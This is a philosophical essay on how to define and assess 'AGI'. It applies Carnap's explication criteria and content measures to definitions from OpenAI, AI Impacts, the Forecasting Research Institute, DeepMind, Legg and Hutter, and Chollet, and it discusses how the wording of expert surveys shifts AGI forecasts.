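It is better to report the four scores side by side than to add them into a total, because Carnap gave no weights and simplicity can't make up for a definition's failure to serve its purpose. If one definition is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on one, it is the better choice. Otherwise, the choice has to depend on the stated purpose.

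### Whether similarity and fruitfulness conflict

Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that two of Carnap's criteria, fruitfulness and similarity, are in tension. On their reading, an explicatum is fruitful when it leads people to discoveries that would have been impossible or much harder with the old concept. It can do that only if it differs from the old concept, but it must also be similar enough to the old concept to be about the same thing. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization.

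This conflict comes from the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford raised in 1942 in an essay on G. E. Moore. A correct analysis of a concept gives us the same concept, so we learn nothing from it, and if we do learn something, the analysis must have changed the concept and is incorrect. Carnap knew of the exchange between Langford and Moore, and he avoided the paradox by no longer requiring the new concept to be identical to the old one. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that this only weakens the conflict, because the two concepts must still be somewhat similar.

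The history of logic shows how a more precise definition can lose content. In the debates of Plato's Academy, people argued by example and analogy as well as by strict proof. Aristotle defined a narrower kind of argument, in which the conclusion follows necessarily from what the speakers have laid down. He then built a formal system for a still smaller class, arguments with two premises, in forms such as "All A are B" and "Some A are not B". Each step made the concept more exact but left out arguments that people had been using.

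Similarity and fruitfulness can conflict, but "paradox" seems too strong a word for this. Similarity mainly concerns the clear cases, whereas we can learn something from how a new definition sorts the borderline ones. With six borderline scenarios, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to decide them all while keeping all fourteen clear verdicts, though some would be unreasonable, such as counting one system as AGI but not another that is better at everything. One of the 64 may group together systems that share important properties, in which case Ruth and Omar could have a more fruitful concept without losing any clear case. They would face a conflict only if the most useful grouping required changing a clear verdict, as it did when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. That depends on the subject, and nobody knows in advance whether it will happen with AGI.

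### Concept utility

O'Madagain (2019), in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, summarises a numerical measure of fruitfulness that he developed with the philosopher Paul Égré. They start from the idea that we want our beliefs to be both true and informative. If we wanted only truth, we could settle for believing only tautologies. Someone who has just seen a bluebird lay a blue egg can be certain that this bluebird laid one. "All birds lay blue eggs" would be far more informative, but it is almost certainly false. "Bluebirds lay blue eggs" is a sensible compromise between the two.

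Two features of concepts correspond to these aims. The *inclusiveness* of a concept is the number of objects it applies to. Its *homogeneity* is the number of properties those objects have in common, divided by the number of properties that distinguish them. Generalisations are more likely to be true when they cover homogeneous groups, and more informative when they cover large ones. Increasing inclusiveness usually reduces homogeneity. For example, adding robins and crows to a group of bluebirds makes the group larger but leaves its members with less in common. Égré and O'Madagain combine the two features into a single measure of utility, which they use to compare entire classifications of a domain.

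The measure can explain why astronomers counted Pluto as a planet for some seventy years although it was always an odd one. Removing it would have made the planets more homogeneous, but Pluto would then have been alone in its class, with no other members to generalise to. Once astronomers had found Eris and many similar bodies, they could move Pluto into a large class of bodies like it, which also made the planets more homogeneous.

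O'Madagain concludes that one classification can be objectively better than another, but the measure supports this only relative to a list of properties. He assumes a fixed list, mainly of properties that an observer can perceive, and excludes the artificial ones that philosophers invent. It may be possible to agree on such a list for birds and planets, but it is much harder for AI systems. Suppose two systems pass every exam, but only one can also keep a shop's accounts for a month. They would belong to the same group if the list contained exam scores, but to different groups if it contained jobs done.

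He also holds that usefulness for forming beliefs should override every other purpose of a concept. His example is the US government's attempt to define "torture" so that it excluded waterboarding, which would have let officials avoid the charge of breaking the UN conventions. The example shows that a definition can serve its stated purpose and still be unacceptable, because the purpose can be bad. But it doesn't show that usefulness for forming beliefs must always come first. Defining adulthood as starting at eighteen, for example, is a good rule for contracts even though it describes psychological development poorly.

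O'Madagain adds that a broad concept makes a claim more informative only when it is the subject of the claim. In the predicate, a narrow concept is more informative, which is why we learn more from "those are grey wagtails" than from "those are birds". Similarly, a broad definition of "AGI" gives "all AGI systems are dangerous" more content but "this system is AGI" less. So a definition is strong or weak only relative to the claim it appears in.

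### How much a claim rules out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked out how to measure the content of a claim in 1952. List the possibilities and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. For any claim h, let m(h) be the total weight of the possibilities in which h is true. They defined two measures:

cont(h) = 1 − m(h)

inf(h) = −log₂ m(h)

The first is the total weight of the possibilities the claim rules out. The second expresses that weight in bits, so a claim that rules out half the possibilities by weight has one bit, and one that rules out three-quarters has two.

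They needed both measures because the two add up under different conditions. Two unrelated claims that are each true in half of the possibilities, such as predictions about two coin tosses, have one bit each and two bits together. But each has a cont of 0.5, and together they have only 0.75, because each claim rules out the possibility that both predictions are wrong. Cont values add up only if the claims have no excluded possibility in common.

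The idea that a claim's content consists in what it excludes was also central to Karl Popper's philosophy. He held that the more a statement forbids, the more it tells us about the world, because there are more ways we could find it false. He concluded that scientists who want content cannot also want the most probable theories. This follows from the formula if someone uses her own probabilities as the weights. In that case, cont(h) is her probability that h is false, so high content is a reason to find a claim interesting but not a reason to believe it.

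For Ruth and Omar's twenty scenarios, m is the fraction in which a claim is true. "AGI exists" is true in 4 scenarios under A and in 12 under B. With the vague word, it is true in at least 6 scenarios, the clear cases, and at most 12, if all 6 borderline cases count.

| Meaning of "AGI" | Clear cases kept | Scenarios in which AGI exists | Content of "AGI exists" | Content of its denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
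| Definition A | 12 of 14 | 4 | 0.8 (2.32 bits) | 0.2 (0.32 bits) |
| Definition B | 13 of 14 | 12 | 0.4 (0.74 bits) | 0.6 (1.32 bits) |
| The vague word | all 14 | 6 to 12 | 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The contents of a claim and of its denial always add up to 1, so a definition that strengthens a prediction weakens its denial by the same amount. Under A, predicting AGI by 2030 rules out sixteen of the twenty scenarios, and denying it rules out four. Under B, the prediction rules out eight and the denial twelve. Omar doubts that AGI is near, and it is no coincidence that he proposed A, which makes the denial he has to bet on much safer. Two sceptics who both say "no AGI by 2030" may also have taken very different risks if they define AGI differently.

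The table also shows when a definition does more than make a word precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between deciding cases that were indeterminate and changing cases that were clear-cut, and Carnap allowed both. If Omar had only decided the borderline cases, the content of "AGI exists" could have been at most 0.7, which he would have reached by excluding all six. A reaches 0.8 only because it also drops two systems that everyone would have called AGI. So Omar is wrong to say that he and Ruth now mean the same as before, only more exactly, and he needs to show that the purpose of the bet justifies the change.

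Two different claims can have the same content. "AGI exists" has a content of 0.4 both under B and on the broadest reading of the vague word. But the broadest reading includes all six borderline systems and no clear negative, whereas B leaves out one borderline system and includes a clear negative, the system that memorised its exam answers. In an extreme case, a definition that covered only four borderline scenarios would give "AGI exists" a content of 0.8, the same as A, although the claim would not be true under both definitions in any scenario.

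### The choice of scenarios and weights

These figures depend on how Ruth and Omar divided up the possibilities. If they had split each of the six clear AGI scenarios in two, according to whether the system can also control a robot, they would have 26 scenarios, of which A would cover eight. The content of "AGI exists" under A would then fall from 0.8 to 0.69, even though the definition was the same.

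The split can also change which of two definitions gives "AGI exists" more content. Compare A with a second definition that covers five of the borderline scenarios and nothing else. With twenty scenarios, "AGI exists" has more content under A (0.8) than under the second definition (0.75). After the split, it has less content under A (0.69) than under the second (0.81). Ruth and Omar could produce similar reversals by giving some scenarios more weight than others.

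No one has found a uniquely correct set of weights. Carnap was still looking for one in 1950, as part of his work on confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later allowed larger and larger classes of measures, and most of his successors require only that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Figures such as 0.8 and 0.4 therefore illustrate how a comparison works, but they are not facts about a definition.

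Some comparisons hold however we divide or weight the possibilities. B covers twelve scenarios, including all four that A covers, so "AGI exists" is true under B whenever it is true under A, and m cannot be higher for A than for B. The claim made with A rules out everything that the claim made with B rules out, plus eight more scenarios. By the same reasoning, A gives a stronger claim than any reading of the vague word that keeps all six clear cases.

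B gives a weaker claim than the narrowest reading of the vague word, since it covers the six scenarios in that reading and six more. But B and the broadest reading each cover a scenario that the other leaves out, so their content is equal, at 0.4, only because of the weights. In such cases, listing the scenarios on which the two differ is better than reporting a number.

### The bridging premise

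People who used the old word often want to keep the conclusions they drew with it. Suppose that a company shows in 2030 that its system meets definition B, and a newspaper concludes that employers will soon need far fewer office workers. The argument seems to be:

1. If AGI exists, employers will need far fewer office workers.
2. AGI exists.
3. So employers will need far fewer office workers.

The first premise was plausible when "AGI" had its old meaning, and the second is true when it means B. The argument uses the word in two senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow. To repair it, the newspaper has to add a *bridging premise*, a separate claim that the conclusion drawn from the old meaning also holds under the new one. Here the bridging premise would be that if a system passes the professional exams in most fields, employers will need far fewer office workers. The newspaper would have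 to support this empirical claim with evidence. B covers twelve of the twenty scenarios, and the claim is false in four of those twelve.

The corresponding premise for A holds in all four of its scenarios. But A does badly when people argue in the opposite direction, from the absence of AGI to the safety of office jobs. Employers need far fewer office workers in eight of the sixteen scenarios, and A covers only four of those. In the other four, the jobs disappear even though there is no AGI by A's standard. Under B, there are no such scenarios. On these invented figures, a union that wants to know when it can stop worrying should therefore use B, and an investor who wants to be sure the savings are real should use A.

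Strawson's complaint that explication changes the subject is easier to assess once the bridging premise is explicit, because a critic can then ask for the premise that supports a particular conclusion. If the explicator has a good one, the change of subject does no damage to that conclusion. Otherwise, she can still use her definition but has to give up the conclusion.

Psychologists face the same problem when they define well-being by a questionnaire and then make claims about well-being in general. The philosopher Elina Vessonen, whose proposal Österblom discusses, thinks they should either argue for the broader claim or limit it to what the questionnaire measures, for example by writing that income is associated with well-being "as expressed in questionnaire Q". Leland Wilkinson similarly recommends calling a variable "IQ test score" instead of "intelligence". A company that followed this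 advice would announce that its system had passed the professional exams in most fields, and anyone drawing conclusions about office jobs would need a further argument.

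## AGI defined by human work and human performance

Many definitions of AGI compare machines with human workers, and every such comparison depends on several choices. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A claim about jobs should also specify what share of the tasks the machine must do, at what cost, and with how much supervision. It should also specify whether employers must be using the machine or whether it is enough that somebody could build it. If a definition leaves any of these choices open, each reader can make it differently.

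### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This explicates the replacement sense of the word and preserves the clear cases, since it excludes a chess engine and includes a machine that could do anything a person can do. The definition is simple but not exact, starting with the word "most".

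Suppose that a hundred people work equal hours. Forty do office work for $100,000 a year each, and sixty build, cook or nurse for $40,000. A system outperforms all forty office workers but can do nothing else. It has mastered 40% of the work measured by hours but 62.5% measured by wages ($4 million out of $6.4 million), so it counts as AGI only by wages. Now suppose that competition from the system cuts office pay by three-quarters. It then covers only $1 million out of $3.4 million, or 29%, and no longer counts as AGI by either measure. OpenAI could avoid this by valuing work at the wages of a base year, as economists do with prices when they measure growth, but its Charter doesn't specify one.

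The Charter also leaves open whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones, how much the machine may cost, and how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. A 2026 column in Infobae, an Argentine news site, treats valuable work and autonomy as separate requirements and looks for a measure of each. For valuable work it uses GDPval, a benchmark in which judges blindly compare a model's output with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. GPT-4o won or tied 12.4% of the comparisons, and GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9%, a figure OpenAI reported in December 2025. For autonomy it uses results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's results from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an expert about 12 hours and about 80% of tasks that take about 70 minutes.

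The GDPval figure does not show that models had already passed the Charter's test for work, because a tie is not outperformance. The tasks also came complete and well specified, whereas working out what needs doing is a large part of many jobs.

The vagueness matters because OpenAI has promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival might be two years from outperforming people at most office work but ten years from outperforming them at most work of all kinds. Whether the promise applied would then depend on how the definition was read, and OpenAI, which would have to stop competing, would choose the reading. The definition is good enough for a mission statement, but it isn't fruitful for deciding when the promise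 applies.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely than the Charter does, as systems "generally smarter than humans", a description that mentions neither work nor autonomy. A machine that only answers questions might meet this description but not the Charter's. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published this year focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

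The Charter's definition excludes systems that can do many things only passably, including the early language models that Agüera y Arcas counts as AGI. "AGI exists" in this sense supports conclusions about jobs much better than the vague claim does. But the definition leaves out what people meant about learning and about unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. "There is no AGI yet" in this sense also offers little reassurance, because a system could help someone build a weapon long before it outperformed people at most paid work.

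### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 using two much stricter definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both questions, respondents had to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

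That settles the questions of share, cost, supervision and deployment. It leaves open whether a machine must beat the typical worker or the best one, and how large a "task" is, since writing a paragraph and running a hospital are both tasks.

"Machines" is plural, which makes more difference than it seems to. Compare two claims:

1. For every task, there is some machine that does it.
2. There is some machine that does every task.

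The second implies the first, but not vice versa. A million specialised machines, each as narrow as a chess engine, could together meet the definition of HLMI even if none of them was general. To infer the second from the first, we would have to assume that nobody would automate everything that way because building one general system would be easier. This assumption about engineering is plausible, but it isn't part of the definition.

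A single task that machines can't do is enough to show that HLMI has not arrived, but no finite number of tests could show that it has. The prediction "HLMI by 2040" is also much more specific than its denial. It rules out almost every future anyone has described, while the denial is compatible with machines that do all paid work except one trade. A government that waited for HLMI before acting would therefore have no warning of such machines. The definitions have been more useful for tracking opinion, because AI Impacts has asked about them in almost the same words for a decade.

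### The 90th-percentile professional

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It reports a survey, run between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of the institute's monthly panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters with unusually good records.

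This definition specifies which humans to compare the system with, and it removes Omar's objection about the pipe. But a 90th percentile requires a ranking, and while chess players have one, nobody has ranked head teachers or diplomats in a way their colleagues would accept. "Mainly non-physical" also has borderline cases, such as surgery and teaching small children. The operative wording doesn't limit the system's price or how much supervision it can have. Because of the word "every", a system that outperformed 90% of professionals in every field except diplomacy would not be AGI.

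AGI in the Institute's sense neither implies HLMI nor follows from it. The Institute's definition sets a higher standard of performance but leaves out physical work and cost. Cheap machines that beat the typical worker at everything, including plumbing, might still do worse than the best tenth of lawyers, and a system that beat those lawyers might be unable to do physical work. The Institute's definition therefore seems better than HLMI for discussing risks that arise from planning, persuasion or research, but it is worse for assessing the claim that people will have no paid work left.

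The Institute deals with borderline cases by having panelists forecast whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This guarantees an answer, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction about how other people will interpret the wording. A forecaster in 2026, for example, has to guess how her colleagues will read "mainly" in 2045.

Reports of such forecasts can easily misstate them. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the Institute had reworded an earlier result after criticism. The original wording gave 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say the scenario best matched the world. These claims are very different, because someone who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the scenario should assign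 zero probability to a majority choosing it.

### A grid instead of a threshold

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI* in 2023. It is the only one of these definitions that allows for degrees. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is the level of a system's abilities, and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

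*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the upper rows of the grid. A system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it exceeds everyone. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, is Virtuoso but narrow. Systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI", the lowest row above no AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the definition of the general column, which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

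"Skilled adults" is a better reference group than "humans". The median adult cannot translate Czech, so a machine's translations must be compared with those of the median Czech translator for the result to mean anything. The grid also records performance regardless of how the system achieves it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues think physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite.

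Morris and colleagues leave the list of tasks open and do not say how many make a "wide range", or how to count them. The evidence about people is also thin. Placing a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults requires testing skilled adults on the same tasks, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, says that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees instead. This objection to the dimension that gives AGI its name seems right, because a system that gained a thousand new skills might not move on the grid.

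The two dimensions are also less independent than a grid suggests. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance threshold, so raising the threshold can narrow that range. The same system can therefore be general at the Competent level but narrow at the Expert level.

On Carnap's criteria, the grid is less simple than the other definitions but closer to how people talk when they call one system more general than another. It is fruitful for describing progress, as "warmer" was before thermometers. It is less useful for a bet, unless the parties name a row. Aguilera Briones notes that the Competent level matches most earlier conceptions of AGI, but the Emerging row is also labelled "AGI". "AGI exists" was therefore already true in 2024 if the speaker meant the Emerging row, and it ruled out very little. A claim that Virtuoso AGI exists rules out far more, but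 the two claims are easily confused when the level is omitted.

| Definition | Which humans | Which work, and what share | Cost | Supervision | Feasible or deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Open | "Most" valuable work, by an unnamed measure | Open | "Highly autonomous", no threshold | Open |
| HLMI | Human workers, typical or best | Every task | Lower than people's | None | Feasible |
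| Full automation of labour | Human workers, typical or best | Every occupation | Lower than people's | None | Feasible |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Open | Open | A system with the ability |
| Levels of AGI, Competent row | Median skilled adult | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Open | Not part of the grid | A system with the ability |

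### How far the wording moves forecasts

AI Impacts asks researchers separately about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour, and their forecasts for the two differ widely. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Earlier and later rounds also put full automation well after HLMI.

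| Year of the answers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 labour figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years from the survey. The newest row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 and based on answers researchers gave in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the survey's dates and adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

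None of these years is the median of the researchers' own answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, so that F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The choice of curve must matter more for the later milestone, because its date, 2116, was 93 years ahead. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their probabilities for 2116 had to be extrapolated from the fitted curve.

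Forecasts also depend on the share of tasks that AI must be able to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of these tasks in 10 years. The median forecast for a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of them was 25 years, and raising the share to 99% doubled it to 50 years.

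The Institute's experts, in 2026, gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the condition that this happens, their median year was 2050, and that of the superforecasters was 2047. The condition is easy to drop, and dropping it changes the claim. The experts' figures imply a probability of AGI by 2050 of roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what they said. (The result is only rough, because medians taken across a panel need not multiply as one person's probabilities do.)

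The Institute's definition excludes physical work, which should make AGI arrive sooner. Yet its experts' date is eight years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for machines that can do everything, even though those respondents answered more than a year earlier, when models were much weaker. Differences between the groups surveyed, the 90th-percentile requirement and the need to persuade a panel could each explain some of the gap. By contrast, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to be strong evidence, but it's hard to believe that a fifth of researchers would have said the same of HLMI.

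### Content or framing

Taken literally, HLMI implies full automation of labour if occupations consist of tasks, because machines that can do every task can then do every occupation. The gap between 2047 and 2116 therefore can't show that full automation of labour is the stronger claim. Anyone with consistent beliefs must think full automation at least as likely as HLMI by any date, yet the researchers as a group put it about seventy years later. This need not mean that any one person gave contradictory answers, since AI Impacts often puts different questions to different random subsets of its respondents.

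Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and they list several possibilities. Only the question about HLMI included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Suppose that researchers gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2116 on that assumption, and no chance otherwise. For their overall estimate to be 50%, they would have to think a major disruption 37.5% likely, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Some may think so, but it seems unlikely that most do.

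Respondents may also have read the words differently from how AI Impacts meant them. They may have pictured physical work for occupations and mental work for tasks, or thought of employers actually replacing staff, despite the instruction. If so, the two groups were forecasting different events because of how they understood the questions, not because of the definitions themselves.

The order of the questions may also matter. Before estimating when full automation of labour would arrive, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group was not asked to name a last task. People often read "every" loosely, as in "everyone was at the party", but thinking of a hard case tends to make them read it strictly.

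In a simple model, each occupation consists of 20 tasks, and machines can do any given task with probability p, independently of the rest. The share of occupations that machines can do completely is then p²⁰. If machines can do 90% of tasks, they can do only 12% of occupations, and if they can do 99% of tasks, they can do 82%. In this model, a respondent who took "every task" to mean about nine in ten would give a date when most occupations still needed people. Real tasks are not independent, since a machine that can write one kind of report can usually write another, so the actual gap between the share of tasks and the share of occupations is smaller.

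AI Impacts found that framing alone can have a large effect on these forecasts. It gave respondents the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but asked some for the year by which HLMI would reach a fixed probability and others for the probability by a fixed year. The first group's answers put HLMI 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, a factor of two. In the combined forecasts, HLMI was 24 years away and full automation of labour was 93, a ratio of almost four, so it would take two effects of that size, multiplied together, to produce the whole gap.

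On this evidence, most of the gap probably comes from how people read and approached the questions. AI Impacts could test this with four versions of the question, asking about tasks or occupations, with or without first asking people to name the one that would be automated last. If naming that task first moved the HLMI date by several decades, the order of the questions would explain the gap; if the date didn't move, the word "occupation" would. Until somebody runs this test, neither 2047 nor 2116 is a good answer to "When do experts expect AGI?" The change between survey rounds is more informative, because both dates became earlier after 2022 while the wording stayed nearly the same.

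### A system that does 60 per cent of every job

Suppose a system can do 60% of the tasks in every occupation better and more cheaply than the people who do them now, but cannot do any job in full. An accountant could give it the bookkeeping and the first draft of the accounts, but she would still have to question the client and decide what to do about a missing invoice.

HLMI has not arrived, because 40% of tasks remain. Full automation of labour has not arrived either, and progress towards it, measured by the number of fully automated occupations, is zero. The system also does not meet the Institute's definition, because it is not better than a good professional at any whole occupation, no matter how well it does the parts it can do.

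The Charter doesn't settle whether this system is AGI. The system outperforms people at most work if work is counted by tasks, but at none if it is counted by occupations. If work is counted by hours, the answer depends on how much time the remaining tasks take. The system is also hardly "highly autonomous" if a person has to divide each job into tasks and assign them to it. OpenAI could therefore announce AGI and a critic could deny it, with both quoting the Charter accurately.

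On the grid, the system could be Competent AGI or higher. It beats the people who do these tasks for a living, and it does so on most non-physical tasks if the 60% figure holds for those too. If it can't learn new skills, someone could still object to that rating.

A second system might do all the tasks in 60% of occupations and none in the rest. If every occupation has the same number of tasks, the two systems do equally many. But the second is AGI under the Charter's definition on either count, if it works alone and those occupations make up most of the economic value. It still does not meet the Institute's definition or either of AI Impacts' definitions.

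The accountant wants to know whether she will keep her job. Suppose her firm has ten accountants and the system does 60% of their hours. If demand for accounts stays the same, the firm may need only four accountants, and the other six would lose their jobs even though AGI doesn't exist by three of these definitions. If cheaper accounts bring in more clients, the firm may keep all ten. So for the system that does part of every job, she can't infer her prospects from whether AGI exists without also assuming something about demand.

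Risk depends most on which 40% is missing. A system that cannot carry out a months-long plan without help poses a different danger from one that can do so but cannot cook or lay bricks. These definitions all count tasks or occupations without giving extra weight to the abilities that would make a system hard to control.

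## AGI defined by tested abilities and learning efficiency

Some researchers define general intelligence without mentioning jobs. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure how well a system does across every possible environment, François Chollet measures how efficiently it learns, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues test it on a list of human mental abilities. Such definitions could include a dangerous system that no employer would use, provided they measure the abilities that matter.

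### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced many experts' informal definitions to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. A game of chess fits this pattern, and so does a day at an office. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

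Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- E contains all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.
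- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

Legg and Hutter had to use unequal weights because E is infinite. They favour simple environments because they think intelligent reasoners follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people taking an IQ test are expected to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

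The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. So does Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, and would score higher still if it stored more of its past or looked further ahead. But Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score. They suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for processing input from the human senses. People are the clearest case of general intelligence we have, so this raises a serious doubt about the measure's similarity to the ordinary concept of intelligence.

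The formula is exact, but nobody can compute it. To know K(μ), we would have to know that no program shorter than the one we have describes the same environment. We could try running all the shorter programs, but some would never stop, and no general method can tell us which, so we could keep finding shorter programs without ever being sure that we have the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and offer an approximation as a step towards a practical test.

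Legg and Hutter expected this difficulty and defended their definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence, roughly, as one with no pattern, although they can test for only some patterns. If they defined randomness by their tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed every test, and it would count as random. This is a good argument for keeping a definition separate from its tests, but it is of little help to a court that has to decide this year whether a company has built AGI.

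The score also depends on the reference machine. Suppose agent X earns all the reward in environment M and none in N, while agent Y does the opposite. If M needs a 3-bit program and N a 5-bit one, X gains 1/8 from the two environments and Y gains 1/32. On a different machine, M might need five bits and N three, and Y would gain more. Changing machines can lengthen any program by at most the length of a translator between the two machines, but even a 10-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

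Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change in this way, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines are simple. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites the more damaging result that any software agent is optimal on some reference machine. Roughly, someone could design a machine on which all the short programs describe environments that reward whatever the agent already does. Allowing only simple machines would exclude such designs, but there is no agreed way to decide which machine is simplest.

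*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does seem to have a gap, because even if a reasoner should prefer simple hypotheses, it doesn't follow that simple environments matter more when we measure her success. A program that describes a hospital or a power grid would be very long, so an agent could fail completely in both and lose almost nothing from its score.

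Universal intelligence is therefore exact only once someone has fixed the reference machine, and even then two judges could not check each other's results. The formula is short, although much of its complexity is hidden in K. It is fruitful in the way Carnap wanted logical concepts to be, because it supports theorems. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible score, and mathematicians have proved that it eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can. But Ruth and Omar couldn't use the measure for their bet, because they could not compute any agent's score and the formula sets no threshold for calling a system AGI.

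### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Ruth's definition B wrongly covered a system that passed its exams because its makers had trained it on the answers. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that every test of skill has this weakness, because developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. With unlimited data, even a program that only looks up the most similar past situation in a table could master a video game. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

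Chollet also explains why researchers keep deciding that a task does not need intelligence once a machine can do it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and could have learned many other things instead. We can't infer this about a chess program that plays well. If he is right, people who stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence were correcting a mistaken inference, so it is unfair to accuse them of moving the goalposts.

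His own definition equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence is

I = the average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience)].

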